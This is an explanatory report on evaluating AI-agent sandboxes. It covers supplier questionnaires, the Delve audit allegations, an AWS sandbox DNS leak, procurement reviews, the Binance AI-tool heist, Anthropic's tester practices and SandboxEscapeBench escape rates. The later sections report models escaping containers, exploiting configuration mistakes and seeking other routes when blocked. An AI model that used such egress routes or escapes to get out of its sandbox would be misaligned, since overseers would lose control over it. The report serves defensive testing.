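All of these documents depend on an auditor having done the work. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, alleged that in many cases no auditor had done it. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accuses the company of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and of producing identical reports for its clients, which audit firms then allegedly signed without independent checks. If the allegations are true, Delve both prepared the evidence and judged it, which the profession's independence rules forbid.

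deepdelver, whose account is partly first-hand, says Delve's software offered ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents that clients only had to accept. The software reportedly also published a page of security measures before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test and a data recovery exercise that deepdelver's employer never carried out. deepdelver admits that the employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable and shows that a client can go along with false paperwork.

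The broader claims, about what the auditors did and what Delve's leaders knew, are inferences from leaked reports and other clients' experiences. deepdelver writes that Delve denied everything when clients asked and blamed jealous competitors. The post is an unhappy client's accusation, not the finding of a court or professional body, and its account of Delve's denial is also in that client's words.

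Similar wording in two reports is weak evidence of fraud, since companies that use the same software and criteria may well describe their controls in similar terms. Identical test results would be much harder to explain. Delve's pricing is also suggestive. deepdelver reports that the company cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been only $30 an hour.

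Other companies in the trade have raised broader concerns. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market for these reports to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint sells compliance services itself, and its warning about the industry is not evidence about Delve.

A buyer can easily ask the audit firm directly whether it issued the report, and look up the firm's licence and latest peer review. It can also check whether the system description mentions the supplier's actual products and cloud host, or would fit almost any software company. These checks would catch a crude fake, but they wouldn't reveal an auditor who accepted invented evidence, and the supplier pays the auditor.

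### An answer that matched the documentation

Paperwork can also mislead when everyone involved is honest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a Code Interpreter in which agents run code inside Firecracker microVMs. Its documentation used to describe sandbox mode, one of the network settings, as an isolated environment "with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that code in this mode could still make DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. These lookups reach outside servers and can carry data in both directions, so an attacker who got code running in the sandbox could have used them to send commands in and take files out.

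If a buyer had asked AWS in August 2025 whether sandbox mode blocked external access, an AWS employee could have checked the documentation and answered yes in good faith. A procurement officer who then compared the answer with the documentation would have found that they agreed. A yes to the CAIQ's question about separating customers would have been correct, because the fault did not involve other customers' sandboxes.

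BeyondTrust reported the fault on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, citing "other factors", and said it was working on a sturdier one. On 23 December it told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead, which now described "limited external network access".

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". Sandbox mode was supposed to reach Amazon's storage service, S3, which customers wanted, and it needed DNS lookups to do so. AWS directed customers who wanted complete isolation to VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a private network that the customer controls. The new wording was accurate, but a buyer who read "limited" would probably have thought of S3. Only someone who knew that DNS lookups can carry data would have asked about them.

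BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and on 15 April AWS blocked the route after all. By then Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported the same fault. It had been in contact with AWS about it since November, according to an engineer's account at haitmg.pl (2026). The engineer tested the network settings on 26 April and found that AWS had tightened sandbox mode, but that VPC mode still allowed the leak unless the customer added a DNS firewall. AWS says in its statement that customers can control DNS in VPC mode, but it also promises "complete network isolation", which a hurried buyer could take to be the default.

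The permissions attached to the sandbox determined how much an attacker could have taken. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all the S3 storage in the customer's account and every secret in its secrets store. A questionnaire that covers network access and account permissions on separate pages, perhaps for different people to answer, may hide the risk they create together.

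### Ten questions for a sandbox supplier

The standard questionnaires leave out most of these details, so the billing company has to ask for them. The questions below are based on the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines and the faults described so far. Each one asks for a fact the supplier can document, because a supplier can say yes to almost any question about whether it takes isolation seriously.

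| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Which isolation engine and version will run our sandboxes, and how quickly do you install security fixes? | A version record from the hosted service, with the dates of recent fixes |
| Who last tried to escape from the sandbox, and what did they find? | The test report, with its date, scope, engine version and results of any retest |
| What do our sandboxes share with other customers' sandboxes? | An architecture diagram and results from tests between two customer accounts |
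| With internet access off, what traffic can still leave, including DNS lookups and calls to your own services? | A complete list, and logs of blocked attempts over several protocols |
| What network access does a new sandbox have before we change anything? | Settings exported from a newly created sandbox |
| Which credentials can code in the sandbox read, including any that your platform supplies? | An inventory from a running sandbox, with the permissions of every default role |
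| Which of your staff and systems can open or change our sandboxes? | A list of privileged roles, and a sample of approvals and access logs |
| What remains after a sandbox ends, and for how long? | The retention schedule, and a test in which a new sandbox looks for old data |
| How would you detect an escape, and how soon would you tell us? | A sample alert, the incident plan and a deadline in the contract |
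| Which parts of this product did your auditors examine, and what has changed since? | The full SOC 2 report, the ISO statement of applicability and a dated list of new features |

The fourth question would have exposed AWS's problem if the person answering had tested the sandbox or asked an engineer who knew how it worked. Someone who only looked up the documentation would have given another wrong answer, which is why vendors are asked for logs in the evidence column.

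Some suppliers will refuse to share a test report or will offer only a one-page summary, perhaps with good reason, since a full report can help attackers. The company can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or ask to read the report on a call. If the supplier still refuses, the company should record the question as unanswered so that whoever tests the sandbox later knows to check it. If it copies a "yes" from a sales page instead, they may skip the test.

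During negotiations, procurement should also ask for permission to test the service, because the supplier has more reason to agree then. E2B's terms require written consent before anyone runs a test against its service.

### How much the answers are worth

Delve and AWS are individual cases, so they don't show how often good paperwork goes with good security. To measure that, a researcher would need questionnaire answers from many suppliers and a reliable record of their later breaches. Insurers are in the best position to try, because they ask applicants about security and later receive claims from the ones they insure.

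Such a comparison would still have serious weaknesses. The answers mostly concern the policyholder's own offices and computers, whereas the billing company wants to know about a product the supplier rents out. Careful companies may both fill in forms well and suffer fewer breaches for other reasons, which would make the form look more useful than it is. Some breaches never lead to a claim, and others go unnoticed. Even a strong statistical link would describe suppliers on average, so it could help the billing company choose which ones to examine closely, but it wouldn't show whether a particular egress filter worked.

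Still, the standard documents have advantages. A supplier can complete the CAIQ once and give the same answers to every buyer, which costs much less than a separate technical test for each. Because every supplier answers the same questions, a procurement officer can compare five suppliers in an afternoon and drop any that have no process for fixing flaws or reporting breaches. A SOC 2 auditor can also look at the supplier's access records and staff procedures, which an outside tester attacking the sandbox would not see.

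A buyer can also enforce written answers if the contract makes them part of the supplier's promises. A false answer may then entitle the buyer to damages or let it end the agreement, though many large cloud providers offer smaller customers only standard terms. Testers can also check the product against written answers. Because AWS had written "no external access", BeyondTrust could show that the product did less than its documentation promised.

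A contract can require the supplier to notify customers when it changes an answer or a security description. Such a clause would have prompted AWS's customers to review sandbox mode again when AWS changed its wording. A company that can't negotiate one can at least save a dated copy of every page it relies on. BeyondTrust had to link to an internet archive to show the original wording of AWS's documentation.

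## Running the internal approval: what procurement can and cannot see

Once the supplier has answered, the billing company's own staff decide whether to rent the sandbox. Published procedures differ in detail, but a typical approval has eight steps.

| Step | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The manager who wants the sandbox | A form describing the product and its planned use |
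| Risk tier | Security office | The manager's form |
| Questionnaire | Supplier-risk analyst | The supplier's answers, certificates and test summaries |
| Security architecture review | Security engineer | Diagrams, exported settings and sometimes tests |
| Legal terms | Company lawyers | The draft contract |
| Exceptions | A senior manager who accepts the risk | A list of unmet requirements |
| Sign-off | Procurement and the budget holder | The earlier approvals |
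| Renewal | Procurement, with security if something has changed | Updated answers from the supplier |

### From request to signature

The requesting team usually starts the process and has considerable influence over what follows. According to Drexel University's *Third Party Risk Management*, the department that wants a service fills in a form about it, and the security office uses that form to decide whether to carry out a full assessment. Arcadia University has a no-assessment tier for products that pose no risk to its data or systems, which it identifies through a few opening questions.

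Some products never reach the first form. Montclair State University's *Vendor Risk Review (HECVAT/VPAT)* exempts software when someone opens an account directly on the supplier's site and uses no university login, integration or data. A developer at the billing company could meet similar conditions by trying a sandbox with made-up invoices. Connecting the company's repository would end the exemption, but the developer would have to realise this and tell someone.

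For a full assessment, many universities use the HECVAT, a security questionnaire for higher education. York University has the supplier complete it and provide a standard contract, while the requester fills in a separate risk form and describes how staff will use the software. Reviewers using the template in the University of Memphis's *Third-Party Vendor Data Security & Privacy Review* (2025) also attach the supplier's certificates and penetration test summaries.

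The deadlines are short. Montclair allows five to ten business days once it has all the documents. York promises an assessment within three weeks if the forms are accurate. The University of Arkansas's *About HECVAT (Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit)* estimates a week or two and warns of longer waits in July and at the start of each semester. That is enough time for a reviewer to read a questionnaire and a SOC 2 report carefully, but hardly enough to examine an isolation engine too.

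At GitLab, which makes software for developers, the *Technical Security Validation* adds a separate check by a security engineer. The employee responsible for the product has five business days to answer each request for evidence. After ten business days without an answer, the engineer escalates the request, then follows up every week until all the evidence arrives. The engineer's own ten-day deadline starts only then. This is sensible because a team can't force an approval through by sending its evidence late.

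Arkansas requires the security review to come before the legal review and the purchase request, so the lawyers can still ask for whatever the reviewer found missing, as long as they hear about it. At Montclair State University, the security review doesn't cover the contract, which the university's lawyers examine separately. If the billing company also separates the two reviews and its analyst finds that the supplier doesn't promise to report escapes, the analyst has to tell the lawyers before anyone signs.

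When a supplier fails a requirement, the company may still accept the risk. According to GitLab's *Security and Technology Operational Risk Management (STORM) Program & Procedures*, senior leaders decide each year how much risk GitLab will tolerate. Such limits help a manager decide whether to grant an exception, but the manager also needs to understand the particular fault. For example, a manager who reads "The supplier has not shared its escape test" may think only paperwork is missing unless somebody explains what the test was for.

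Approvals expire, and at Arkansas a review is valid for 12 months. Montclair reviews again every two years, or sooner if the supplier, the service or the data changes significantly. Even a yearly cycle is slow for a sandbox, because a patching delay like E2B's could begin and end between reviews.

### What the company's own staff do better

An outside tester may discover that the agent's cloud role can read 40 storage folders. The billing company's staff know that one holds customers' bank details and another has been empty since 2023. They also know which login system the company uses, who leaves next month, and whether the agent needs the role. BYU–Hawaii collects this kind of information through its *vendor risk assessment*, asking whether a product will handle personal data, which laws apply, and whether the product works with the university's login system.

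Procurement also brings together people who might otherwise never discuss the product. GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management* describes a supplier review, built into the company's purchasing process, that involves its privacy, legal, IT and personnel teams. For the billing agent, a privacy officer might object to sending customer records to a sandbox abroad, even if the sandbox were technically excellent. A penetration tester would probably consider that question outside the job.

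Internal reviewers can also withhold approval, and Montclair forbids staff to sign, pay or start a pilot until they have it. An outside tester can usually only recommend that a client wait. Internal reviewers can return every week at little extra cost to ask why a permission has expanded and check whether the supplier has delivered a promised fix.

The company's lawyers can negotiate the incident-notice clause, which sets how soon the supplier must report a security failure. How well the clause protects the company depends on how the contract defines "incident". If it means a confirmed loss of the company's data, and another customer's code escaped onto a shared host, the supplier could spend weeks working out whose data the code had reached before it had to warn the company. A better clause would cover any escape from a sandbox on the service, and the reporting period would start when the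 supplier first suspected one.

An audit clause gives the buyer a right to check the service, but a vague promise of "reasonable" audit rights may only get it a copy of the next SOC 2 report. The billing company's clause should specify the test reports and the permission to test that it has already asked for, and set a deadline for fixing whatever a test finds. The contract should also require the supplier to keep logs long enough for an investigation. These terms won't stop an agent from escaping, but they entitle the company to information and legal remedies that it would otherwise have to request as a favour.

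### What procurement misses

Procurement approves a sandbox's supplier, but many of the sandbox's faults lie in its settings. GitLab's *TPM.1.01* calls for a security review of each new supplier and a report giving the supplier's risk level. Two teams could use the same approved sandbox, one with internet access blocked and the other with it open, and the report would apply equally to both.

Defaults like the open internet access in E2B's Codex sandbox make this worse. Northflank, another sandbox supplier, can run its product in a customer's own cloud account. *AI-agent sandbox security checklist* (Emeni, 2026), written for Northflank, warns that the network policies there allow all traffic in a given direction until the customer writes a rule for it. A buyer could approve Northflank because it offers network policies and then never write one.

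Montclair accepts a HECVAT that a supplier completed for another university, provided it covers the same service. This saves work and makes sense, because most of the answers would be the same for any customer. But answers that apply to any customer can't describe the network rules that Montclair's own staff will choose.

Turning on a new feature in an existing account, such as Vercel's private network connections, may also fail to prompt the review that buying the software again might. The University of Massachusetts (UMass) points out that nearly every modern software product now contains AI, and that the university's own buyers may not know it.

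University of Montana's *Vendor IT Risk Assessment* requires a newer version of the questionnaire when a supplier adds AI to existing software, and Arcadia University may reassess a product when its use or features change. Both rules depend on someone noticing the change and reporting it. The billing company's platform team is more likely than procurement to notice a new setting in the control panel, so that team should have to report it.

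Installing a free package usually involves no purchase. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software provider. The assistant recommended an outside package that the attacker had poisoned, and the developer's session installed it. The attacker stole access tokens and spread a self-copying program through about 100 internal code repositories. Another employee later installed a second poisoned package, which the attacker had published under the provider's name.

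Mandiant doesn't discuss the company's purchasing rules, so the case can't show that procurement failed. But reviewing the assistant's supplier would not have revealed much about a package the assistant recommended months later. Mandiant, which sells security services, advises checking such recommendations against an approved list and routing downloads through an internal package store, both of which engineers have to build and maintain.

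Tools that a company builds for itself can escape review in the same way, because there is no supplier to send a questionnaire to. BYU–Hawaii advises that systems the university hosts itself "can and should" go through a similar assessment, with extra questions such as whether the servers run a current operating system. Without a rule like this, a company might spend weeks examining a rented sandbox but never formally review a home-built agent with wider access.

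Procurement also relies on the requesting team for its facts. York's three-week deadline depends on the requester's form being accurate, and Drexel uses such a form to decide how much further to look. Even a truthful form can become outdated. In March, the billing manager may correctly write that the agent will edit code in a test repository. By September, the agent may have a token for the live repository while procurement still has the March form.

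Exceptions are hard to end for a related reason. Suppose a senior manager lets the billing team start without an escape-test report because the agent will handle only test data for three months. The team benefits from the exception, and nobody has much reason to end it, so the agent may have production access by the time the three months are up. Emeni advises recording the substitute protections, the person responsible and evidence that the exception has expired. An automatic cut-off would be stronger, because the team would have to ask for an extension.

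### Binance's internal AI tool

In October 2026, hackers who had taken over an internal AI tool stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. If Binance built the tool itself, its procurement staff may never have had a reason to examine it.

Muncaster (2026) summarises Binance's own account of the theft in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September they used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer.

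On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach the AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one whose computer Binance had replaced. On those machines they found a token that let its holder deploy software containers. Nine days later they used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and within four minutes they had drained a large amount of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

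Neither account mentions any review of the tool before the theft. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the company found them inadequate. The rebuild doesn't show whether anyone had reviewed them earlier, or whether managers had overruled a reviewer's concerns.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, later said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which cites Yahoo Finance, reports her saying that overly broad access granted for internal AI tools might be connected to the theft, but the final technical cause was still unknown. Neither report explains who approved the wider access or whether it was meant to be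 temporary.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal said that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The rest relied on familiar methods and weaknesses, including an overly broad deployment permission. Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his point doesn't depend on it. A better review of the AI tool would still have left a powerful token on an engineer's computer.

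A supplier questionnaire would have been of little use here. Binance's own staff knew enough to review internal access. They could have asked which computers the tool could reach, who could give it instructions, and what an attacker could do with an ordinary engineer's account. Since the theft, Binance has invited three outside security companies to carry out audits, but that doesn't show that outsiders would have caught the problem in time.

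### An internal security team is different from procurement

Internal review may be good enough when a capable security team does it, with engineers who can log in to the sandbox, try forbidden connections and stop the launch if one succeeds. People who argue for internal review often have such a team in mind. Procurement might also stop a launch, but usually because a document is missing or an answer is unsatisfactory, so their argument may not hold for a company whose internal review consists of a form and a signature.

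The power to block software and the power to examine it directly don't always go together. At Montclair, no one may buy software until the reviewers approve it, but they work from the supplier's documents. GitLab's application security team looks for flaws in new features of the company's own software, but GitLab's *Application Security Review Process* calls this review "non-blocking". Developers carry on during the review, and any flaws go through the usual process for fixing them.

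That is reasonable for a feature that GitLab can correct in its next release, but not for the billing agent's cloud role, which could let the agent permanently delete company records on its first morning. Somebody therefore needs the authority to withhold the role until the tests pass, and that person shouldn't report to the manager waiting for the agent. Emeni recommends blocking production use whenever a supplier or an internal platform team can't make its security boundary testable.

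An internal team could have found several of the faults described so far, but it would have needed time, skill and permission to test. A good engineer, for example, could have found the DNS leak in AWS's sandbox mode in an afternoon and questioned the starter role's broad permissions the same day.

The team would have much more trouble reviewing the provider's side, which it can't inspect directly. Few companies employ anyone who could have found the flaw behind the Vercel escape. The team's familiarity with the company's own systems is also a problem. Having another team do the testing can partly correct for this, but that team may share the same assumptions and will still answer to the same chief executive.

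### When an approval has become a formality

Published procedures show how approval should work, but a company has to check its own records to see what happens in practice. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because teams may learn the rules and drop bad requests before filing them. A year of reviews with no conditions, follow-up questions or changes to plans is more worrying, because the reviewers are then probably just collecting documents.

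Dates can also show that the team treated the review as paperwork for a decision it had already made. This is the case if the agent's first log entry is older than its approval, if the company renews every exception on its expiry date with the original explanation pasted in, or if the named owner has since left.

A company should also check whether its metrics encourage careful review. GitLab lists the number of active and new suppliers each quarter as a metric for third-party risk management, alongside monitoring through audits. That number helps with planning staff time, but it would be the same if every sandbox had open internet access. A team judged mainly on volume or speed has little reason to spend a week following up one awkward answer from a supplier. Counting the faults reviewers find, and how many the company fixes before launch, would encourage reviewers to look for faults.

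Reviewers are now considering using AI to read suppliers' questionnaire answers. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, held a webinar in August called *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026). According to its announcement, the questionnaires demand a lot of time and expertise. A model may well spot a contradiction that a tired analyst would miss. But if the supplier also uses a model to write the answers, a questionnaire could be completed and reviewed without anyone at either company having checked the sandbox.

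The billing company can easily test its own process by picking one sandbox approved in the past year and asking whoever signed the approval which internet addresses the agent can reach, which credentials it can use, and when somebody last checked. That person doesn't need to know the answers by heart, but should be able to find a dated test result or name the engineer who has one.

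## Testing the sandbox as it is configured

Whoever signed the approval can produce a dated test result only if somebody has run the test. Most of the tests for the billing agent's sandbox are configuration checks, which a good engineer could probably finish in a day or two. The engineer needs made-up billing records, the provider's written permission, and a list of what the sandbox should allow. The agent gets no real credentials until the sandbox passes these tests.

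| Test | What the engineer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Effective settings | Reads the network rules, files, tools and permissions from inside a running sandbox | They match the approved scope, and any extra entry has an owner and a reason |
| Outbound connections | Tries approved and unapproved addresses over several ports and protocols | Approved addresses answer and all others fail |
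| Name lookups | Looks up an outside name that the agent doesn't need | The lookup fails and no query leaves the sandbox |
| Internal services | Lists what each reachable service returns, then requests something outside the agent's task | Each service performs only the operations in the scope |
| Secrets | Plants a dummy secret, then searches variables, files and snapshots | The search finds the dummy and no real secret |
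| Separation | Leaves a marker file in one sandbox and looks for it from a later run and from a second customer account | The marker appears nowhere else |
| Logs and stop control | Compares the logs with the tests already run, then stops a busy sandbox | The logs show every attempt, and everything stops within the agreed time |
| Escape test | Has people or a model try to get out, inside a second sandbox | Nobody gets out, and the monitor reports the attempts |
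| Repetition | Runs the checks again after every change | The results match the last ones, or somebody approves the difference |

Each test of a barrier needs to be paired with an attempt that should succeed. If the sandbox's network connection is broken, attempts to reach forbidden addresses will fail even if the sandbox would have allowed them, so the engineer also has to reach an approved address. The dummy secret has the same purpose, because a search that misses it would probably miss a real secret too.

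Network tests come near the start because open connections are common and quick to find. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, looked at several agent incidents from 2026. In most of them, the agent used network access that somebody had granted deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox.

### Requested settings and effective settings

In April 2026 the security company Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, which was then in public beta. Pluto created a sandbox with limited networking and allowed one GitHub host. Inside the sandbox it found a signed token listing seven hosts for the egress filter to permit. The six extra hosts included Anthropic's main and staging servers, an internal package store and an outside error-reporting service.

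Anthropic's control plane still returned a configuration that showed only the GitHub host. An engineer who checked the settings there would have found exactly what the customer had requested.

The extra hosts probably have ordinary purposes, and in a later guide Pluto called such access "expected" because the sandbox has to communicate with Anthropic's systems. But data might be sent to any permitted host, and in another Anthropic product, documents could leave through Anthropic's own servers. Pluto's evidence is the list in the token, not a record of successful connections to all six hosts, so a customer would still have to test what an agent could send to each.

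Pluto reported its findings to Anthropic, but its article includes no reply. *Cloud environment setup*, Anthropic's current documentation, says that limited networking permits no hosts unless the customer adds some, and it doesn't mention the six extra hosts. Either Anthropic has removed them since April or the documentation leaves them out, and a customer can check from inside a running sandbox. Anthropic can also change the list of package sites that one of its settings permits. It doesn't keep earlier versions of a customer's settings, and it advises customers who change them often to keep their own record.

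A direct test can also show that a setting is safer than it looks. One entry in the token suggested that another sandbox could reuse it, but the filter rejected the token when Pluto tried this. Other settings exempted traffic to the cloud metadata service from the egress filter. Cloud machines collect their configuration and sometimes credentials from this internal address, but a separate firewall blocked the traffic. An engineer who only read the settings could have missed the six hosts and reported two faults that didn't exist.

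Sometimes a setting never takes effect. In September 2026 GitHub released a tool that checks the rules companies set for its Copilot coding agent, because badly formed files "can prevent policies from being enforced". *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by the consultancy Convective, reports this and recommends starting a fresh session after every change and checking which rules the session has loaded. Convective also warns that some tools run without a sandbox when they can't apply a rule. Copilot's local sandbox stops with an error instead, as does METR's platform at its stricter level.

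### Connections, lookups and internal services

A tester who sees one connection fail may wrongly conclude that the sandbox blocks all outside connections. In derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, a researcher describes asking another Anthropic agent to contact a server that the researcher controlled. The connection timed out on one port but succeeded on another. Anthropic closed the report because the product was working as designed. That may be a fair answer to a bug report, but the billing company has to compare the result with its own scope. If the scope forbids outside connections, the sandbox fails the test even if it works as designed.

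The engineer should also test each stage of a task. Harbor's *Network Policy*, written for a framework that runs agents in sandboxes from several providers, describes a network rule that applies while the agent works but not during setup. With such a rule, a test from inside the agent's session would not show what an installation script could reach during setup. Support for each kind of rule also differs between providers.

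Internal and external connections also need separate tests. One default network policy for Docker's sandboxes blocks private networks and the metadata service but allows internet access. A sandbox with that policy would pass a test for blocking internal services but fail one for blocking outside connections.

Web search and other supplier-run tools need a separate test. In Claude Managed Agents, limited networking also restricts web search and page fetching, but unrestricted networking does not. The billing company can check whether page fetching is restricted by asking the agent to fetch a harmless page from an unapproved site.

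GitLab (2026) points out that companies often overlook a service's own connections when they add it to an allowlist. The package mirror's connections therefore need a separate test, run from the machine that hosts it. The mirror passes if it can reach the approved package sources and nothing else.

*sandbox-probe*, by the security consultancy ControlPlane, describes a free tool that automates some of this work. The tool runs inside a sandbox and reports which resources code there can reach. ControlPlane runs it repeatedly on several products to track changes. The tool doesn't protect against an agent that alters the report, so an engineer should run it directly where possible instead of asking the agent to do so.

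### Secrets, separation and the stop control

The search for secrets should cover everything the agent can read, including its instructions and any files the company attaches. Pluto found that an agent in Claude Managed Agents could read all of these, but secrets in the service's separate vault never entered the sandbox. If the billing company uses a credential broker, the engineer also gives the broker a dummy token and checks that it blocks a request to send the token to an unapproved destination.

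To test separation between runs, the engineer leaves a marker everywhere a task can write, including caches and snapshots, and then checks whether a new task can read any of them. Anthropic promises that each session gets its own sandbox and shares no files with others, which this test can check quickly. Testing separation between customers requires a second account. Passing that test rules out obvious mistakes, such as two accounts sharing a storage folder, but not a flaw in the isolation engine or a side channel.

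By this point the engineer has made dozens of forbidden attempts and can use them to test the logs. Each attempt should appear with its time, destination and sandbox. Some logs can't meet that standard. Docker's network log, for example, summarizes web requests, so the engineer would have to check whether a name lookup appears anywhere else.

The agent must also not be able to change the log. In Claude Managed Agents, the log is stored outside the sandbox, so a compromised agent can't rewrite it. But someone with the right key can delete a session's whole history, and Pluto advises companies to archive sessions and restrict who may delete them.

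The engineer should test the stop control while the sandbox is busy. They start a long task that launches other programs, stop it, and check that every program has ended and every connection has closed. The broker must also reject further requests, because deleting the sandbox doesn't cancel a token that has already left it. The company should decide in advance how long stopping may take. A minute might be reasonable for an agent that edits code on a branch, but far too long for one that can delete customer records.

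### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic published them on 31 August, after its models had reached real computer systems during outside tests. The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

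By default, these tests now run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model's servers, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers check the configuration before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

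Before the evaluation begins, the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

Testers must also confirm that the task is possible, since an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. They list the targets, permitted actions and network limits in each prompt, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. During the run, a monitor with access to the scope watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent leaves the scope, the monitor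 alerts a person and ends the run.

Live monitoring fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier practice of reviewing a sample of transcripts after most high-risk evaluations. If reviewers read one transcript in 20, they have a 5% chance of reading the one run that went wrong, and even then they read it too late to prevent the harm.

Anthropic also searched transcripts of its own recent evaluations with automated monitors. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems. Automated monitors can miss things, but the result fits the Coalition for Secure AI's observation that agents mostly go through openings people have left.

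The practices don't apply to ordinary customers, whose models have safeguards on, but the billing company can still use most of the practices. For instance, it can give the agent an impossible task in a closed test sandbox and see whether the agent stops and reports the problem or looks for another route.

The second sandbox is harder to arrange when a company rents the first one, because the company can't put the provider's machines inside its own sandbox. If the provider has a self-hosted edition, as E2B does, the company can test a copy inside a virtual machine. But the hosted service may run a different version, so the result may not apply to it. For the hosted service, the company needs either the provider's own test results or the provider's consent to a supervised test.

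### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can escape a sandbox that has a known weakness. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 scenarios, each with a weakness that the researchers planted in a container or the software around it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still in a closed environment. The model succeeds if it reads a file stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. The researchers tell the model to escape, but not which weakness to look for.

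A security expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5, and two others rated them independently, with substantial agreement. In the first round each model had five attempts at each scenario. The table shows the results for the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Level | What an escape requires | Estimated time for an expert | Scenarios | First-round result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
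| 1 | Noticing an obvious configuration mistake | Under 10 minutes | 3 | Most runs succeeded |
| 2 | Using a well-known method | 10 to 30 minutes | 3 | Most runs succeeded |
| 3 | Specific knowledge of a flaw, or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 7 | 40% succeeded |
| 4 | Research into a complex flaw | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 2 | None succeeded |
| 5 | Deep knowledge of the kernel or container software | 1 to 2 hours | 3 | None succeeded |

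Across all levels, both models succeeded in about half their runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, much worse than its predecessor GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out. A company that tests its sandbox with a model that stops early or refuses the task may wrongly conclude that the boundary is strong. A pass should therefore include evidence that the model kept working on the task.

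According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in the first round used a publicly known weakness. While building the benchmark, the researchers also found models escaping by four unintended routes, two of which used default login details left in the outer virtual machine. A second sandbox therefore needs its own configuration check before anyone relies on it.

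Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues added newer models and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5. It succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs, or about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in roughly 65% of theirs.

Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed escape attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That assumes somebody is monitoring the sandbox, so a company running an escape test should check that a crash raises an alarm. Across the newer models, 18 of 75 crashes brought down the virtual machine as well as the container. A similar crash on a shared host could interrupt other customers' work.

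These rates don't measure how likely the billing agent is to escape from a well-maintained microVM, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, left out active monitoring, and excluded escapes from virtual machines. But the benchmark does show that a company can't assume a configuration mistake will go unnoticed just because finding it takes skill, and many first-round runs cost only about a dollar.

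### What a number of clean runs can show

When a company reports that no agent escaped during its tests, readers need to know how many times the agents tried. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is the rate *p* at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.01, or 1%, so the result is still compatible with a fault that appears about once in every 100 runs. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

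| How often the fault shows | Chance that 300 runs reveal it | Chance that 1,000 runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |

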